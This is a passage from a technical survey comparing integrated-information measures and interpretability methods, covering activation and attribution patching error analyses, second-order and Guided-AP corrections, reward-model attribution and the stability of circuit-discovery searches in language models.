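The first two measures can move in opposite directions even in a system of two nodes. At each step, a node's new value is 0.4 times its own previous value, plus 0.4 times the other's, plus noise with a variance of 1. The two noise terms have a correlation of c, as they would if some of the noise came from a common outside source. Raising c does not change the connections between the nodes.

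All the variables are normally distributed, so the exact values follow from the variances and covariances. The table gives them in nats, the unit of information based on natural logarithms.

| Noise correlation c | Whole: past–present information | Sum for the two parts | Whole-minus-sum φ | Information between the parts at one moment | Stochastic interaction φ̃ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.511 | 0.425 | 0.086 | 0.125 | 0.211 |
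| 0.5 | 0.511 | 0.714 | −0.203 | 0.480 | 0.277 |
| 0.9 | 0.511 | 0.958 | −0.447 | 1.309 | 0.861 |

Whole-minus-sum φ falls from 0.086 to −0.447 as the noise correlation rises, and becomes negative at a correlation of only about 0.15. The system as a whole keeps the same amount of information about its past, but shared noise makes the nodes more alike, so each node alone carries more of that information. The formula subtracts each node's contribution, so it subtracts the information they share twice. Mediano and colleagues suggest reading a negative value as a sign that the parts carry overlapping information, since "negative integration" makes little sense.

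Stochastic interaction rises from 0.211 to 0.861 over the same range. At c = 0.9, it exceeds the mutual information between the whole system's past and present, which is 0.511 nats, so part of it can't be information carried over time.

The difference between the two measures is exactly the information that the parts share at one moment. To see why, replace each H(A | B) in the definition of φ̃ with H(A) − I(A; B), which gives

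φ̃ = [ I(X_{t−τ}; X_t) − Σ_k I(Mᵏ_{t−τ}; Mᵏ_t) ] + [ Σ_k H(Mᵏ_{t−τ}) − H(X_{t−τ}) ]

The first bracket is φ. The second is the mutual information between the parts at one moment, which is the same at t − τ and t if the system's statistics are constant over time. At c = 0.9, the brackets are −0.447 and 1.309, and their sum is 0.861 (the last digit differs because of rounding). The 2008 measure did not have this ambiguity because it used a uniform distribution over all states, which makes the parts independent and the second bracket zero.

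More data would not make the two measures agree, because these values are exact. The other measures also disagree. As c rises from 0 to 0.9, integrated synergy falls from 0.193 to 0.016 and causal density from 0.106 to 0.015, while geometric integrated information stays at 0.206. Depending on the measure, shared noise makes the same pair of nodes more integrated, makes them less integrated or has no effect.

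### Eight-node networks

Mediano and colleagues then simulated networks of eight nodes with the same kind of linear dynamics. New measures often come with new ways of choosing the cut. To separate the effect of the measure from the effect of the cut, they considered only the 35 ways of dividing eight nodes into two groups of four, used no correction for size, and took the smallest value of each measure across these divisions.

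They first varied the noise correlation in a network that earlier researchers had optimised for high whole-minus-sum Φ. They also averaged results over 50 random networks for each combination of noise correlation and connection density. The table shows how each measure changed as noise correlation increased.

| Measure | Two nodes | Optimised network | Random networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole-minus-sum | falls below zero | stays positive | falls |
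| Stochastic interaction | rises | rises | rises |
| Integrated synergy | falls | rises slightly | falls |
| Decoder-based | falls | falls | rises |
| Geometric | constant | rises slightly | rises |
| Causal density | falls | falls | falls |

Only stochastic interaction and causal density each respond in a consistent direction, and those two directions are opposite. The direction in which the decoder-based measure and integrated synergy respond depends on the kind of network, so a test on a single network would not show how they behave in general.

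The measures agreed more closely when Mediano and colleagues ranked six networks with uncorrelated noise and the same overall coupling strength. All six measures put a one-way ring and one of the optimised networks in the top two and the fully connected network last. They ordered the middle three networks differently, and two measures ordered the top two the opposite way from the other four. Rank correlations between the measures ranged from 0.77 to 0.89.

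This agreement partly reflects the choice of networks, since the top two and the bottom one stood out on every measure. It also depends on the coupling strength, because with weaker coupling the two networks optimised for high whole-minus-sum Φ score higher on that measure than the ring. Network theorists might not accept the order, since a standard index of "small-world" structure (tight local clusters with short paths between distant nodes) ranks the one-way ring last.

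Mediano and colleagues concluded that integrated synergy, the decoder-based measure and causal density are the most promising measures. They reasoned that a good measure should be highest when the parts are neither independent nor strongly correlated, so that the system combines integration with segregation. This is a reasonable standard for complexity, but it doesn't test how close a measure is to Φ. That can't be tested on these networks, because normally distributed variables have no fixed limits, which leaves the theory's Φ undefined. Comparisons with exact values need small discrete systems, which a later section covers.

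### Tegmark's taxonomy

Tegmark tried to narrow the choice by deriving the possible measures systematically. He describes a system by the probabilities with which each state leads to the next, and asks how badly two independent parts would reproduce them. A measure then follows from four choices:

- how to construct the independent parts (five options, such as replacing the other part's input with uniform noise or finding the parts that fit best);
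- which states to compare (four options: both times together, the whole system's future, or one part's future or past);
- what to assume about the present state (three options: its exact value, its overall distribution, or each part's distribution separately);
- which distance to use between the two sets of probabilities (seven options).

This gives 5 × 4 × 3 × 7 = 420 combinations, but most are zero, undefined or identical to others. Tegmark rates the most relevant remaining measures on whether they are never negative, stay finite for continuous variables, equal zero for independent parts, have a clear interpretation and are practical to compute. He also lists properties that only some researchers demand. For example, the theory's proponents want the measure to be zero when information flows in only one direction, as from the eye's light receptors to the rest of the brain.

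Seven measures remain on Tegmark's shortlist, including the decoder-based measure and stochastic interaction, which he derives independently as the divergence between the system and its best approximation by separate parts. Φ from version 3.0 also remains, although he gives it the lowest mark for practicality.

The criteria do expose some clear failures. Suppose two bits are always equal and never change, although nothing connects them. The whole carries one bit of information about its past, and so does each part, so whole-minus-sum φ is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. A measure that is negative for two unconnected bits is hard to accept as a measure of integration. Stochastic interaction correctly gives zero for the same system.

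Stochastic interaction has the opposite weakness. If an outside source sets both bits to the same random value at every step, the present carries no information about the past, yet stochastic interaction is one bit, while the decoder-based measure is zero. Tegmark considers it debatable whether shared noise should count as integration. No information passes between the parts, but the shared input does link them. His criteria exclude neither measure, so they don't resolve the question that separated the measures in the two-node example.

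This difference is easy to miss in simulations. In 3,000 randomly generated systems, stochastic interaction and the decoder-based measure gave similar values. The two measures differ when shared noise is stronger than the influence of one part on another, and such systems were evidently rare in the random sample. A researcher has to decide whether shared noise should count before choosing a measure, especially for brain recordings, where one outside source can affect many channels at once.

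### Training a language model on intrinsic information

Researchers have also applied substitutes for Φ to language models. In *Toward IIT-Inspired Consciousness in LLMs*, Akbari, Sameti and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to produce text that scores highly on a quantity from version 4.0 of integrated information theory. They don't claim that the trained model is conscious.

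To get a system with on and off units, they took the model's internal representation of each token, reduced it to a few dimensions and set each dimension to 1 if it was above average and 0 otherwise. They counted each pair of consecutive tokens as a transition from one state to the next, and used the frequencies of these transitions to estimate the transition probabilities. With their computing resources, they could calculate Φ for at most three units, so they switched to intrinsic information, which they calculated for four and five units.

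Intrinsic information is the probability of a particular cause or effect given the current state, multiplied by the logarithm of the ratio of that probability to its average. Akbari and colleagues added the values for cause and effect, summed them over all tokens, and rewarded the model for the total as well as for correct answers.

On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the trained model's answers were up to 31% shorter than the original model's. Its accuracy was 23%, compared with 17% for the original model and 40% for a version trained only to answer correctly. On a set of mathematics problems, the answers were 27% shorter with five units, and accuracy stayed at 89%.

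The reward covers only the information postulate and leaves out integration, exclusion and composition, of which integration is the most important omission. Two units that each copy their own previous state have two bits of intrinsic information about their cause and two about their effect, the same as two units that perfectly copy each other. But cutting the first pair apart loses no information, so its integrated information is zero. Training can therefore raise the reward by making each token's state more predictable from its neighbours, which may be why the answers became shorter.

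## The effect of one component: activation patching and its gradient estimates

Researchers can measure the exact effect of one component of a language model, unlike the Φ of a brain, so they can check a gradient estimate of that effect directly. They therefore know much more about the errors of these estimates than about the errors of substitutes for Φ.

### The exact effect and its first-order estimate

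The standard test case is again the sentence with two names. In the original prompt, Tom hands over the keys and the right answer is "Anna". In the donor prompt, Anna hands them over and the right answer is "Tom". Let a be one attention head's output on the original prompt and a′ its output on the donor prompt. M(a) is the model's score for "Anna" minus its score for "Tom" on the original prompt when the head's output is a. Activation patching measures

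Δ = M(a′) − M(a)

If the difference in scores falls from 3.0 to 1.2 when a′ replaces a, the head's effect is −1.8.

Attribution patching, which the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda proposed in 2022, estimates Δ from the gradient ∇M(a), the rate at which M changes with each number in a. If δ = a′ − a is the shift, the estimate is

Δ̂ = ∇M(a) · δ

This is the first-order expansion of Δ. One run on each prompt gives the shifts for all components, and one backward pass gives all the gradients.

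An example with a single number, a, shows how a gradient estimate can go wrong. Let M(a) = 3a − a² and start from a = 0, where the gradient is 3.

| Shift | True effect | Gradient estimate | With second-order term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2 | 6 | 2 |
| 4 | −4 | 12 | −4 |

For a shift of 2, the estimate is three times the true effect, and for a shift of 4 it has the wrong sign. The second derivative is −2, so the second-order term is ½ × (−2) × δ² = −δ². Adding this term makes both estimates exact, because M has no terms above second order.

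Averaging over prompts can introduce a second discrepancy. Kramár and colleagues define a component's importance as the absolute value of its average effect, but their gradient estimate averages the absolute values instead. If a head raises the score by 1 on half the prompts and lowers it by 1 on the rest, its importance is 0 by the definition and 1 by the estimate, even when the gradient gives the exact effect on every prompt. They chose to average absolute values to avoid overlooking components whose estimates differ in sign between prompts.

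### Saturation and cancellation

Kramár and colleagues identified two ways in which attribution patching misses components with large effects. The first involves the softmax function, which turns an attention head's scores for different positions into weights. With two positions, one position's weight is 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), where s is its score minus the other's. Suppose s is 6 on the original prompt and −2 on the donor prompt. The weight falls from 0.998 to 0.119, a change of −0.88. But the curve is almost flat at s = 6, so the gradient predicts a change of only −0.02. Adding the second-order term gives −0.10, about a ninth of the actual change.

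To fix this, they recompute the attention weights exactly and use the gradient only for the rest of the network. Doing this for all heads together takes less computation than running the model two more times.

The other failure occurs when a component's direct effect on the output nearly cancels its indirect effect through later layers. If the direct effect is 1.00 and the indirect effect is −0.90, the total is 0.10, but an estimate that overstates the indirect effect by 10% gives 0.01. Kramár and colleagues therefore repeat the estimate once per layer, each time blocking the gradient through that layer, and average the absolute values. Blocking the layer that carries the indirect effect leaves the direct effect of 1.00, which raises the average. The average no longer estimates the total effect, but it identifies the component as worth measuring.

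AtP* combines both remedies. It is meant to produce a ranked list of candidate components, which the researcher then patches one by one from the top. Patching shows the researcher which components were ranked too high, but they may never reach one that was ranked too low. Kramár and colleagues therefore judge estimators by how many runs it takes to find the components with the largest true effects, not by average error.

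### Curvature downstream of the component

A more general account of the error comes from Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*. They write it as

Δ − Δ̂ = ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

where H is the matrix of second derivatives of M with respect to the component's activation. H describes how the whole network after the component bends the response to a change. If L limits how fast H changes between a and a′, the remainder is at most L‖δ‖³/6.

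Zhang and Wang conclude that most of the error arises in the downstream network, not in the component's own activation function. For neurons, they compared the whole network's curvature with f″(z), the curvature of the neuron's activation function f at its input z. The two differed by factors of 2 to 66 and were almost uncorrelated. Using ½f″(z)δ² as a correction produced errors above 750%.

The conclusion is sound for attention heads, because a head's output enters the rest of the network without passing through an activation function. The evidence is weaker for neurons, because the tested formula omits the rate at which the model's score changes with the neuron's output, which the chain rule requires in the local correction.

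Kramár and colleagues point out that replacing a neuron's value just before or just after its activation function has the same true effect. Yet in their measurements on Pythia-2.8B, the median error of attribution patching was 35.4% before the function and 6.2% after it. Most of the error for these neurons therefore seems to come from the activation function, and a researcher can avoid it without extra computation by taking the gradient after the function.

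### The second-order correction

H is too large to compute in full for most components, but the correction needs only the product Hδ. Differentiating the number ∇M(a) · δ gives this product and requires a second backward pass. Zhang and Wang call the result a Hessian-vector correction.

When the shift is large, the correction can overshoot. Adding a cubic term to the earlier example gives M(a) = 3a − a² + 0.2a³. For a shift of 4, the true effect is now 8.8. The gradient estimate of 12 is off by 3.2, but the corrected estimate of −4 is off by 12.8 and has the wrong sign.

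The multi-step version divides the shift into K equal steps and recomputes the gradient and curvature at the start of each. In the example, two steps give 5.6 and four give 8.0. Doubling the number of steps divides the error by four, in line with the general error bound L‖δ‖³/(6K²).

The table shows some of Zhang and Wang's results for attention heads. The error is the average absolute difference from the true effect on the five heads with the largest true effects, as a percentage of the range of true effects. "Names" is the task with two names. In "years", the model must give a year later than a given one, and in "facts", it must complete factual statements. Integrated gradients, here with ten steps, adds up gradients along the path from a to a′. GIM is another gradient method.

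| Model and task | Attribution patching | One-step correction | Five-step correction | Integrated gradients | GIM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, names | 18.1 | 12.0 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 54.7 |
| Pythia-410M, names | 22.3 | 47.5 | 18.0 | 17.3 | 34.1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, names | 14.8 | 5.7 | 2.9 | 3.2 | 24.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, names | 19.8 | 8.4 | 3.5 | – | 30.6 |
| GPT-2, years | 44.1 | 33.8 | 23.3 | 33.0 | 41.4 |
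| Gemma-2-2B, facts | 51.7 | 43.2 | 40.7 | 40.6 | 77.7 |
| Gemma-2-9B, facts | 60.8 | 57.0 | 56.9 | – | 89.5 |

A single step more than doubled the error for Pythia-410M on the names task, where the shifts are unusually large. Using three or more steps eliminated this increase. On factual prompts, even five steps removed only a small part of the error.

Both multi-step methods should approach the exact effect as the number of steps grows, because the integral of the gradient along the path equals M(a′) − M(a). But for Pythia-410M, integrated gradients had an error of 17.3% with ten steps and 18.5% with 35. Either the gradient changes too sharply along the path for 35 steps to capture, or the estimators and the reference measure slightly different effects, in which case adding steps won't help.

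### Head 11 in layer 4

This error can mislead a search. In GPT-2, head 11 in layer 4 (L4H11) belongs to the circuit that earlier researchers identified for the names task. Its true effect is 0.765, the seventh largest of the 144 heads. Attribution patching estimates the effect at 0.174 and ranks the head 27th, so a researcher who examined only the top 20 would miss it. The one-step correction raises the estimate to 0.404 and the rank to 12th.

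The correction also increased the overlap with the true top ten heads from 80% to 90%. But the benefit was limited to a few important heads, and the rank correlation over all 144 heads did not improve (on Kendall's scale from −1 to 1, it was 0.568 before the correction and 0.567 after).

### A warning score with many false alarms

Since the correction takes extra computation, Zhang and Wang propose a reliability score to decide which estimates need it:

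R = |δᵀHδ| / (2|Δ̂|)

The score is the size of the second-order term relative to the gradient estimate, so a high score means the gradient estimate may be inaccurate. In the first toy example, the score is 0.67 for a shift of 2 and 1.33 for a shift of 4. For L4H11 it is 1.32, well above the suggested threshold of 0.3, but the actual error was even larger, at 3.4 times the gradient estimate.

In a test on 3,600 heads and neurons of Pythia-410M, the threshold flagged 89% of the estimates with a relative error above 50%. But it flagged 40% of all components, and only 36% of those had such an error. The score separated good from bad estimates much better among components with larger shifts.

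The score can also fail completely when the error is third-order. For M(a) = 3a − a³ at a = 0, the curvature is zero, so the score is zero too. But for a shift of 2, the gradient estimate is 6 and the true effect is −2.

### When correcting takes longer than measuring

Patching a head takes one run of the model. Ten-step integrated gradients for the same head takes ten runs and ten backward passes, and the five-step correction takes five runs and ten backward passes. When calculated for each head separately, both methods take more computation than patching, the exact measurement they are meant to replace. Zhang and Wang call integrated gradients infeasible for Llama-3.1-8B, at about 25 days of GPU time per task, but they patched every head of that model to obtain the reference values.

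The second-order correction avoids this problem by computing Hδ for all components together, which takes about 2.8 times as long as attribution patching. But this joint calculation includes interactions between components. Let M = ab, where a and b are the activations of two components, both 0 on the original prompt and 1 on the donor prompt. Patching either component alone has no effect because the other is still 0, and the gradient estimates are correctly 0. But the joint second-order correction assigns ½ to each component because it is calculated as if both changed at once.

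In Qwen3-8B, Zhang and colleagues found that the combined curvature from a head's interactions with all the others was typically 77 times the curvature from the head alone. The joint correction can therefore end up estimating a component's share of a combined effect instead of the effect of that component alone.

### Estimators with other aims

Integrated gradients also has a joint version, which moves all components from their original to their donor values together. For M = ab, it again gives ½ to each component. It is fast enough for large graphs. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) used a five-step variant to score more than 79,000 connections between components in Gemma-2-2B. The joint version is suited to dividing the total change between two prompts among the components, but it doesn't estimate what activation patching measures for each one.

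*RelP* (Jafari, Eberle and colleagues, 2025) aims to match activation patching closely while using about as much compute as attribution patching. It replaces the gradient with coefficients from layer-wise relevance propagation, an older method that distributes a network's output backwards over its parts. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) describes the result as a gradient through a replacement model, which produces the same outputs as the original but treats attention weights and normalisation factors as constants in the backward pass.

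RelP also simplifies the activation functions. GELU, a common one, multiplies its input x by Φ(x), the probability that a standard normal variable is below x (this Φ is unrelated to integrated information). RelP treats Φ(x) as a constant, so its coefficient is the slope of the line from the origin to the current point on the curve. This gives the exact change when the new input is zero, but not generally. If x moves from −2 to 1, GELU rises by 0.89. The gradient estimate is a fall of 0.26, while the RelP estimate is a rise of 0.07, which has the right sign but is much too small.

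RelP needs only one backward pass. On 100 pairs of prompts with two names, its estimates for the outputs of GPT-2 Large's neuron layers had a correlation of 0.956 with activation patching, compared with 0.006 for attribution patching. The improvement was smaller for attention outputs. RelP is still a proxy, because the error of its fixed rules has no known bound.

GIM, by Joakim Edin and colleagues, changes the gradient of the softmax. When the attention weight on one position falls, the weights on the others rise and can mask the effect. GIM removes the part of the gradient that reflects this compensation. It is meant to find connections that together reproduce the model's behaviour, a property called faithfulness. In Zhang and Wang's tests on single heads, GIM was less accurate than attribution patching in 12 of 13 settings. This isn't evidence against GIM for its intended use, because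 a score that exaggerates a head's isolated effect can still help to select a good set.

How the methods compare also depends on how error is measured. On 20 prompts for Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 2.6% for GIM across attention heads, compared with 4.4% for attribution patching, 2.9% for AtP* and 1.0% for their own correction. On factual prompts for the same model, GIM had a larger error than attribution patching (75% compared with 69%) when they counted only the five heads with the largest effects.

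### Guided-AP

Zhang and Wang later joined Minxing Zheng to develop Guided-AP, which corrects attribution patching with exact measurements instead of curvature. It relies on the observation that many components' errors on the same prompt have the same sign. For one prompt and one layer of neurons, it works as follows:

1. Estimate every neuron's effect by attribution patching.
2. Sort the neurons by the size of the estimate, divide them into eight equal groups, and patch the same number at random from each, 64 in total.
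3. Calculate the median error of these 64 estimates.
4. Patch the 192 remaining neurons with the largest estimates.
5. Use the exact values for all 256 patched neurons, and add the median error to every other estimate.

The median protects against rare large errors. If five sampled errors are 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03. The mean is 0.20, and using it would make most of the estimates worse.

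Zhang and colleagues compared the methods on layers of Gemma-2-9B. The error in the table is the total absolute error divided by the total absolute effect, and times are in seconds per layer.

| Method | Names: error | Names: time | Facts: error | Facts: time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching | 1.47% | 0.3 | 1.83% | 0.3 |
| Patching the largest estimates only | 1.29% | 2.6 | 1.73% | 1.3 |
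| One-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 19 | 1.76% | 19 |
| Five-step correction of 256 neurons | 1.31% | 169 | 1.76% | 169 |
| Guided-AP | 0.95% | 2.7 | 1.23% | 1.3 |
| Patching every neuron | 0 | 125 | 0 | 53 |

Applying the five-step correction to 256 neurons took longer than patching all 14,336 neurons in a layer. Guided-AP had the lowest error of the approximate methods. In the main experiment, with 100 prompts per task, its mean absolute error was 17% to 26% lower than the error from spending the same time patching only the neurons with the largest estimates. For Qwen3-32B, which has 25,600 neurons per layer, it was 14% to 18% lower.

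The gain depends on how the sample is drawn. When Zhang and colleagues calculated the median error from the 256 neurons with the largest estimates, adding it to the other estimates increased the error in eight of nine settings, because those neurons' errors were not typical of the rest. Sampling also leaves fewer measurements for neurons with large estimates, so Guided-AP is worth using only if the remaining errors mostly have the same sign and are similar in size.

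Attribution patching was already accurate to within 2% here, so the absolute improvement is small. The correction adds the same number to every unmeasured estimate, so it doesn't change their order by signed value. Both Guided-AP and patching the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the ten most important neurons, so the correction is of little use to someone who needs only those ten.

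Another version of Guided-AP uses exact measurements on earlier prompts to correct estimates of a component's average effect over many later ones. Zhang and colleagues took 1,600 exact measurements on 50 prompts, calculated the mean error of the estimates for each attention head they had measured, and added it to that head's average estimate on 100 new prompts. On factual prompts, this lowered the error of the averages by 75% in Qwen3-8B and 79% in Qwen2.5-7B. Using the measured effects themselves as the averages for the new prompts was 6 to 15 times worse than using them to correct the estimates.

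On the names task, however, the correction raised the error in Qwen2.5-7B by 52%, probably because the method measured heads on the prompts where their estimates were large, and their errors on those prompts were not typical. A correction reduces a head's average error only if it has the right sign and is less than twice the size of that error. Even where the correction helped, the initial measurements were worthwhile only for analyses of at least 500 to 2,700 prompts, depending on the setting. For shorter analyses, patching was a better use of the time.

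### Different layers in a reward model

Nadaf's *reward-lens* (2026) shows a much larger disagreement in reward models, but between different quantities. A reward model scores a language model's responses, and developers use the scores to train the language model. The paper compares two ways of locating the source of the score, attribution and activation patching. Each layer of the reward model adds its output to a running total, and a final set of weights turns this total into the score. Attribution, which here is not a gradient estimate, applies those weights to each layer's output separately, so it measures only the layer's direct contribution. Activation patching also includes the layer's effect through later layers.

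Nadaf split each layer of two 32-layer reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, into an attention part and a neuron part, giving 64 components per model. For a pair of responses that differed in helpfulness, attribution in Skywork assigned the largest contributions to the neurons of the last three layers (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91), while patching found the largest effects in the neurons of the first two layers (30.31 and 11.53) and the attention part of the first layer (6.09). The rank correlation between the attribution and patching scores was −0.445. Over three pairs of responses, it averaged −0.256 in Skywork and −0.027 in ArmoRM.

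A large effect in the first layers is unsurprising, because every later layer depends on them. Nadaf attributes the near-zero effects of patching the late layers to redundancy, meaning that other parts of the network compensate for the change. Redundancy can't explain the result for the last layer's neurons, since no later layer can compensate. The final normalisation step may partly explain it, and so may the way the patching aligned two responses of different lengths.

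The exact correlations are weak evidence because there is only one pair of responses for each quality. Whatever the correlations are, the two methods measure different things. Attribution is suited to measuring a layer's direct contribution to the final score, and patching to measuring its total effect.

### What the reference depends on

All these estimators are judged against activation patching, but its result depends on the donor prompt. Suppose a head signals only that a name occurs twice. Both prompts about Anna and Tom repeat a name, so the head's output is the same in both and its measured effect is zero. If the donor prompt were "After Anna and Tom arrived, Ben handed the keys to", no name would occur twice, and the same head could have a large effect. Kramár and colleagues use this kind of donor prompt.

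The measured effect also depends on the direction of the replacement. Let M = ab again, but with both activations at 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the donor prompt. Putting the donor value of a into the original run lowers M from 1 to 0, but putting the original value of a into the donor run leaves M at 0, because b is still 0. Researchers use both definitions of the component's effect, and both are legitimate. They give different results here because a and b affect M jointly, and such joint effects are also the main difficulty in identifying circuits.

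The replacement value also affects how accurate the estimates are. For GPT-2 on the names task, Zhang and Wang found that attribution patching had a median error of 4.9% when the replacement came from another prompt and 13.2% when it was zero.

The output metric can also determine whether a component has any effect. If a head raises the scores of "Anna" and "Tom" equally, it doesn't change the difference between them, but it does raise the probability of "Anna", because all words other than these two become less likely. Kramár and colleagues measured the logarithm of this probability and noted that the difference in scores might favour attribution patching, since it involves one fewer nonlinear step. For neurons in the last layer of Pythia-410M, Zhang and Wang found an error of 38.9% with the difference in scores, 40.9% with the log probability and 33.3% with the score of the correct word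 alone.

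## Sets of components: why circuit searches return different answers

Patching components one at a time isn't enough to identify a circuit, because components can act jointly. There are usually too many sets of components to test them all, so researchers use shortcuts, and different shortcuts often return different circuits for the same behaviour in the same model.

### The smallest circuit as a target

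Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, define several possible targets for circuit searches in plain networks of neurons. A circuit is sufficient for an input if the network still gives the same output with every neuron outside the circuit set to zero. A sufficient circuit is minimal if no smaller part of it is sufficient, and minimum if no sufficient circuit in the network has fewer neurons. A set of neurons is necessary if it shares at least one neuron with every sufficient circuit, so deleting the set leaves none of them intact.

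A minimal circuit can be hard to recognise. Niels and Iván, in *An evaluation of circuit evaluation metrics*, describe a network in which node A performs the task alone, while two other nodes always output +1 and −1, which cancel. Deleting any one of the three ruins the output, so a search that deletes one node at a time keeps all three, although A alone is sufficient. If the researcher treats the two constant nodes as a single node, the same search deletes the pair and leaves only A.

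Deciding whether a sufficient circuit of a given size exists is NP-complete for a single input. Adolfi and colleagues prove that, for all possible inputs, the problem is among the hardest in a class that most computer scientists believe is larger than NP. Listing every set of k neurons out of n takes about nᵏ steps, and their results make it unlikely that any algorithm can avoid this kind of growth in general, even for shallow networks. A fast algorithm also cannot guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the minimum.

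These results describe the worst case, and a trained network may be easier. He and colleagues could find GPT-2 small's minimum circuit for the names task by enumeration because that circuit has only three heads.

It is easy to find a sufficient circuit that contains at least one neuron whose removal breaks it. One can delete neurons in any order until the output changes, then restore the last one. The circuit that remains may still contain many unnecessary neurons, so this is a weaker target than a minimal circuit. Adolfi and colleagues argue that ACDC, a widely used search algorithm, is suited to this target and unlikely to find minimal circuits.

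*Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), by Arthur Conmy and colleagues, introduced ACDC, which searches over edges, the connections from one component's output to a later component's input. GPT-2 small has about 32,500 of them. Starting from the output, ACDC removes one edge at a time and restores it only if removing it changed the model's output by more than a threshold. Many other searches score each edge separately and keep the highest-scoring ones. A third approach is to train a mask, a set of on-off switches for all edges, to preserve the behaviour with as few edges as possible.

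### When either of two components is enough

Suppose two heads have activations a and b, both 1 on the original prompt and 0 on the donor prompt, and the output is M = a + b − ab. The output is 1 if either head is active. Replacing either activation alone leaves the output at 1, so activation patching gives both heads an effect of zero. The gradients, 1 − b and 1 − a, are also zero. But replacing both activations lowers the output to 0.

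A search that keeps the highest-scoring components drops both heads, and the resulting circuit fails. A more accurate estimator wouldn't help, because each head's effect of zero is already exact. Shapley values would give each head 0.5, since a head contributes 1 if it comes first and 0 if it comes second.

When either of two heads is enough for a task, a greedy search drops the one it tests first and then has to keep the other. Conmy and colleagues showed this for ACDC in a small transformer built for the purpose.

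Patching in the opposite direction solves this problem, because restoring either a or b alone, starting from the donor prompt, raises the output from 0 to 1. But it finds neither head in the previous section's example, M = ab, where both have to be active. In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Stefan Heimersheim and Neel Nanda describe both cases and link the first to redundant heads in real transformers.

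Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, therefore search in both the usual and the restoring direction. They classify an edge as interchangeable with others if only the restoring direction finds it, as jointly needed with others if only the usual direction finds it, and as additive if both do. In GPT-2 small's circuit for the names task, interchangeable edges almost always came from heads with the same function, while jointly needed edges typically came from heads with different functions.

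Using both directions also made the results of repeated searches more alike. With circuits of 1,000 edges, it reduced the average number of differences between two runs by about 22 for ACDC and 90 for Edge Pruning, which trains a mask, while faithfulness stayed about the same. The classification is fragile, though, because an additive edge near the cut-off may appear in only one of the two circuits and look like another type.

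Language models contain components that can stand in for each other. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* (Chen, Jin and colleagues, 2026) describes two earlier findings of this. In 2022, Kevin Wang and colleagues found backup heads in GPT-2 small that stay mostly inactive on the names task until a researcher disables the main heads. In 2023, McGrath and colleagues described similar compensation between heads and layers, which they called the hydra effect.

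Chen, Jin and colleagues also measured an extreme case in GPT-2. Removing any one of three particular edges left accuracy on the names task at 99.8% or more, but removing any two lowered it to about 31%. Testing edges one at a time would make all three look unimportant. Random guessing between the two names would be right half the time, so the damaged model tended to choose the wrong one.

### Edge attribution patching with integrated gradients

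Large studies usually score edges by edge attribution patching (EAP), which applies attribution patching to edges and has the same first-order error. In 2024 Michael Hanna and colleagues combined it with integrated gradients, and the result, EAP-IG, is now one of the most common methods. For each pair of prompts, its usual version works as follows:

1. Run the model on both prompts, store every component's output, and subtract the original values from the donor values to get the shifts.
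2. Choose a few points on the straight line between the two prompts' embeddings, the numbers that represent their tokens at the model's input.
3. Run the model forwards and backwards at each point, and average the gradients at every component's input.
4. Score each edge by multiplying the sender's shift by the receiver's average gradient.

The researcher then averages the scores over all pairs of prompts and keeps the highest-scoring edges.

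In the example of the two interchangeable heads, suppose both activations fall steadily from 1 to 0 along the line. The gradient for a, which is 1 − b, rises from 0 to 1 and averages 0.5. Each head therefore gets a score of −0.5, and the search keeps both. But like the joint methods in the previous section, EAP-IG estimates each edge's share of a combined change rather than the effect of changing that edge alone.

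### Repeating the search

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the circuits found by EAP and its variants change when the data or settings change. They used GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B on three tasks involving names, years, and subject-verb agreement.

When the exact effect of every edge in GPT-2 small was calculated on individual prompts, the standard deviation across prompts was often about half the mean effect. For EAP's estimates, it often exceeded the mean. Averaging over prompts reduces the effect of this variation, so it doesn't by itself make a circuit unreliable. If the standard deviation equals the mean, 100 prompts are enough to estimate the mean to within about 10%. But where many edges score near the cut-off, errors of this size determine which of them enter the circuit, just as small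 errors reorder features with similar Shapley values.

Méloux and colleagues next repeated the whole search on altered data. For the first row of the table, they built 100 datasets by drawing prompts from the original with replacement, so some prompts appeared several times and others not at all. Overlap is the number of edges that two circuits share, divided by the number that appear in either. The last column gives the share of inputs on which the circuit's answer differed from the full model's.

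| Change to the data | Average overlap | Different answers |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled prompts | 0.56 | 44% |
| New dataset of the same kind | 0.79 | 30% |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.80 | 15% |

For two circuits of equal size, an overlap of 0.56 means they share 72% of their edges, and 0.79 means they share 88%. New datasets changed the circuits less than resampling did, which is odd because averages over fresh samples of the same size should vary about as much as averages over resamples. The rows may not be fully comparable, since the paraphrasing test, for example, left out subject–verb agreement.

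The method's settings mattered even more. On the years task, seven configurations produced seven different circuits for the instruction-tuned Llama model. Six of them differed from the full model on 19% or 20% of inputs, yet their overlap with the most typical circuit was as low as 0.09. On the names task, the circuits had only 3 to 12 edges and gave a different answer from the model on at least 69% of inputs. Because these circuits don't reproduce the model's behaviour, their disagreement is little evidence about whether good circuits would agree.

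Some of the changes also altered the target. When Méloux and colleagues replaced the donor prompt with random noise of varying strength, the circuits changed with the strength. Different edges may carry small and large disturbances to the output, so circuits found at different strengths could all be correct. The team recommends reporting the overlap under resampling, and tentatively suggests 0.8 as the minimum for calling a circuit stable.

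### Consistency and specificity

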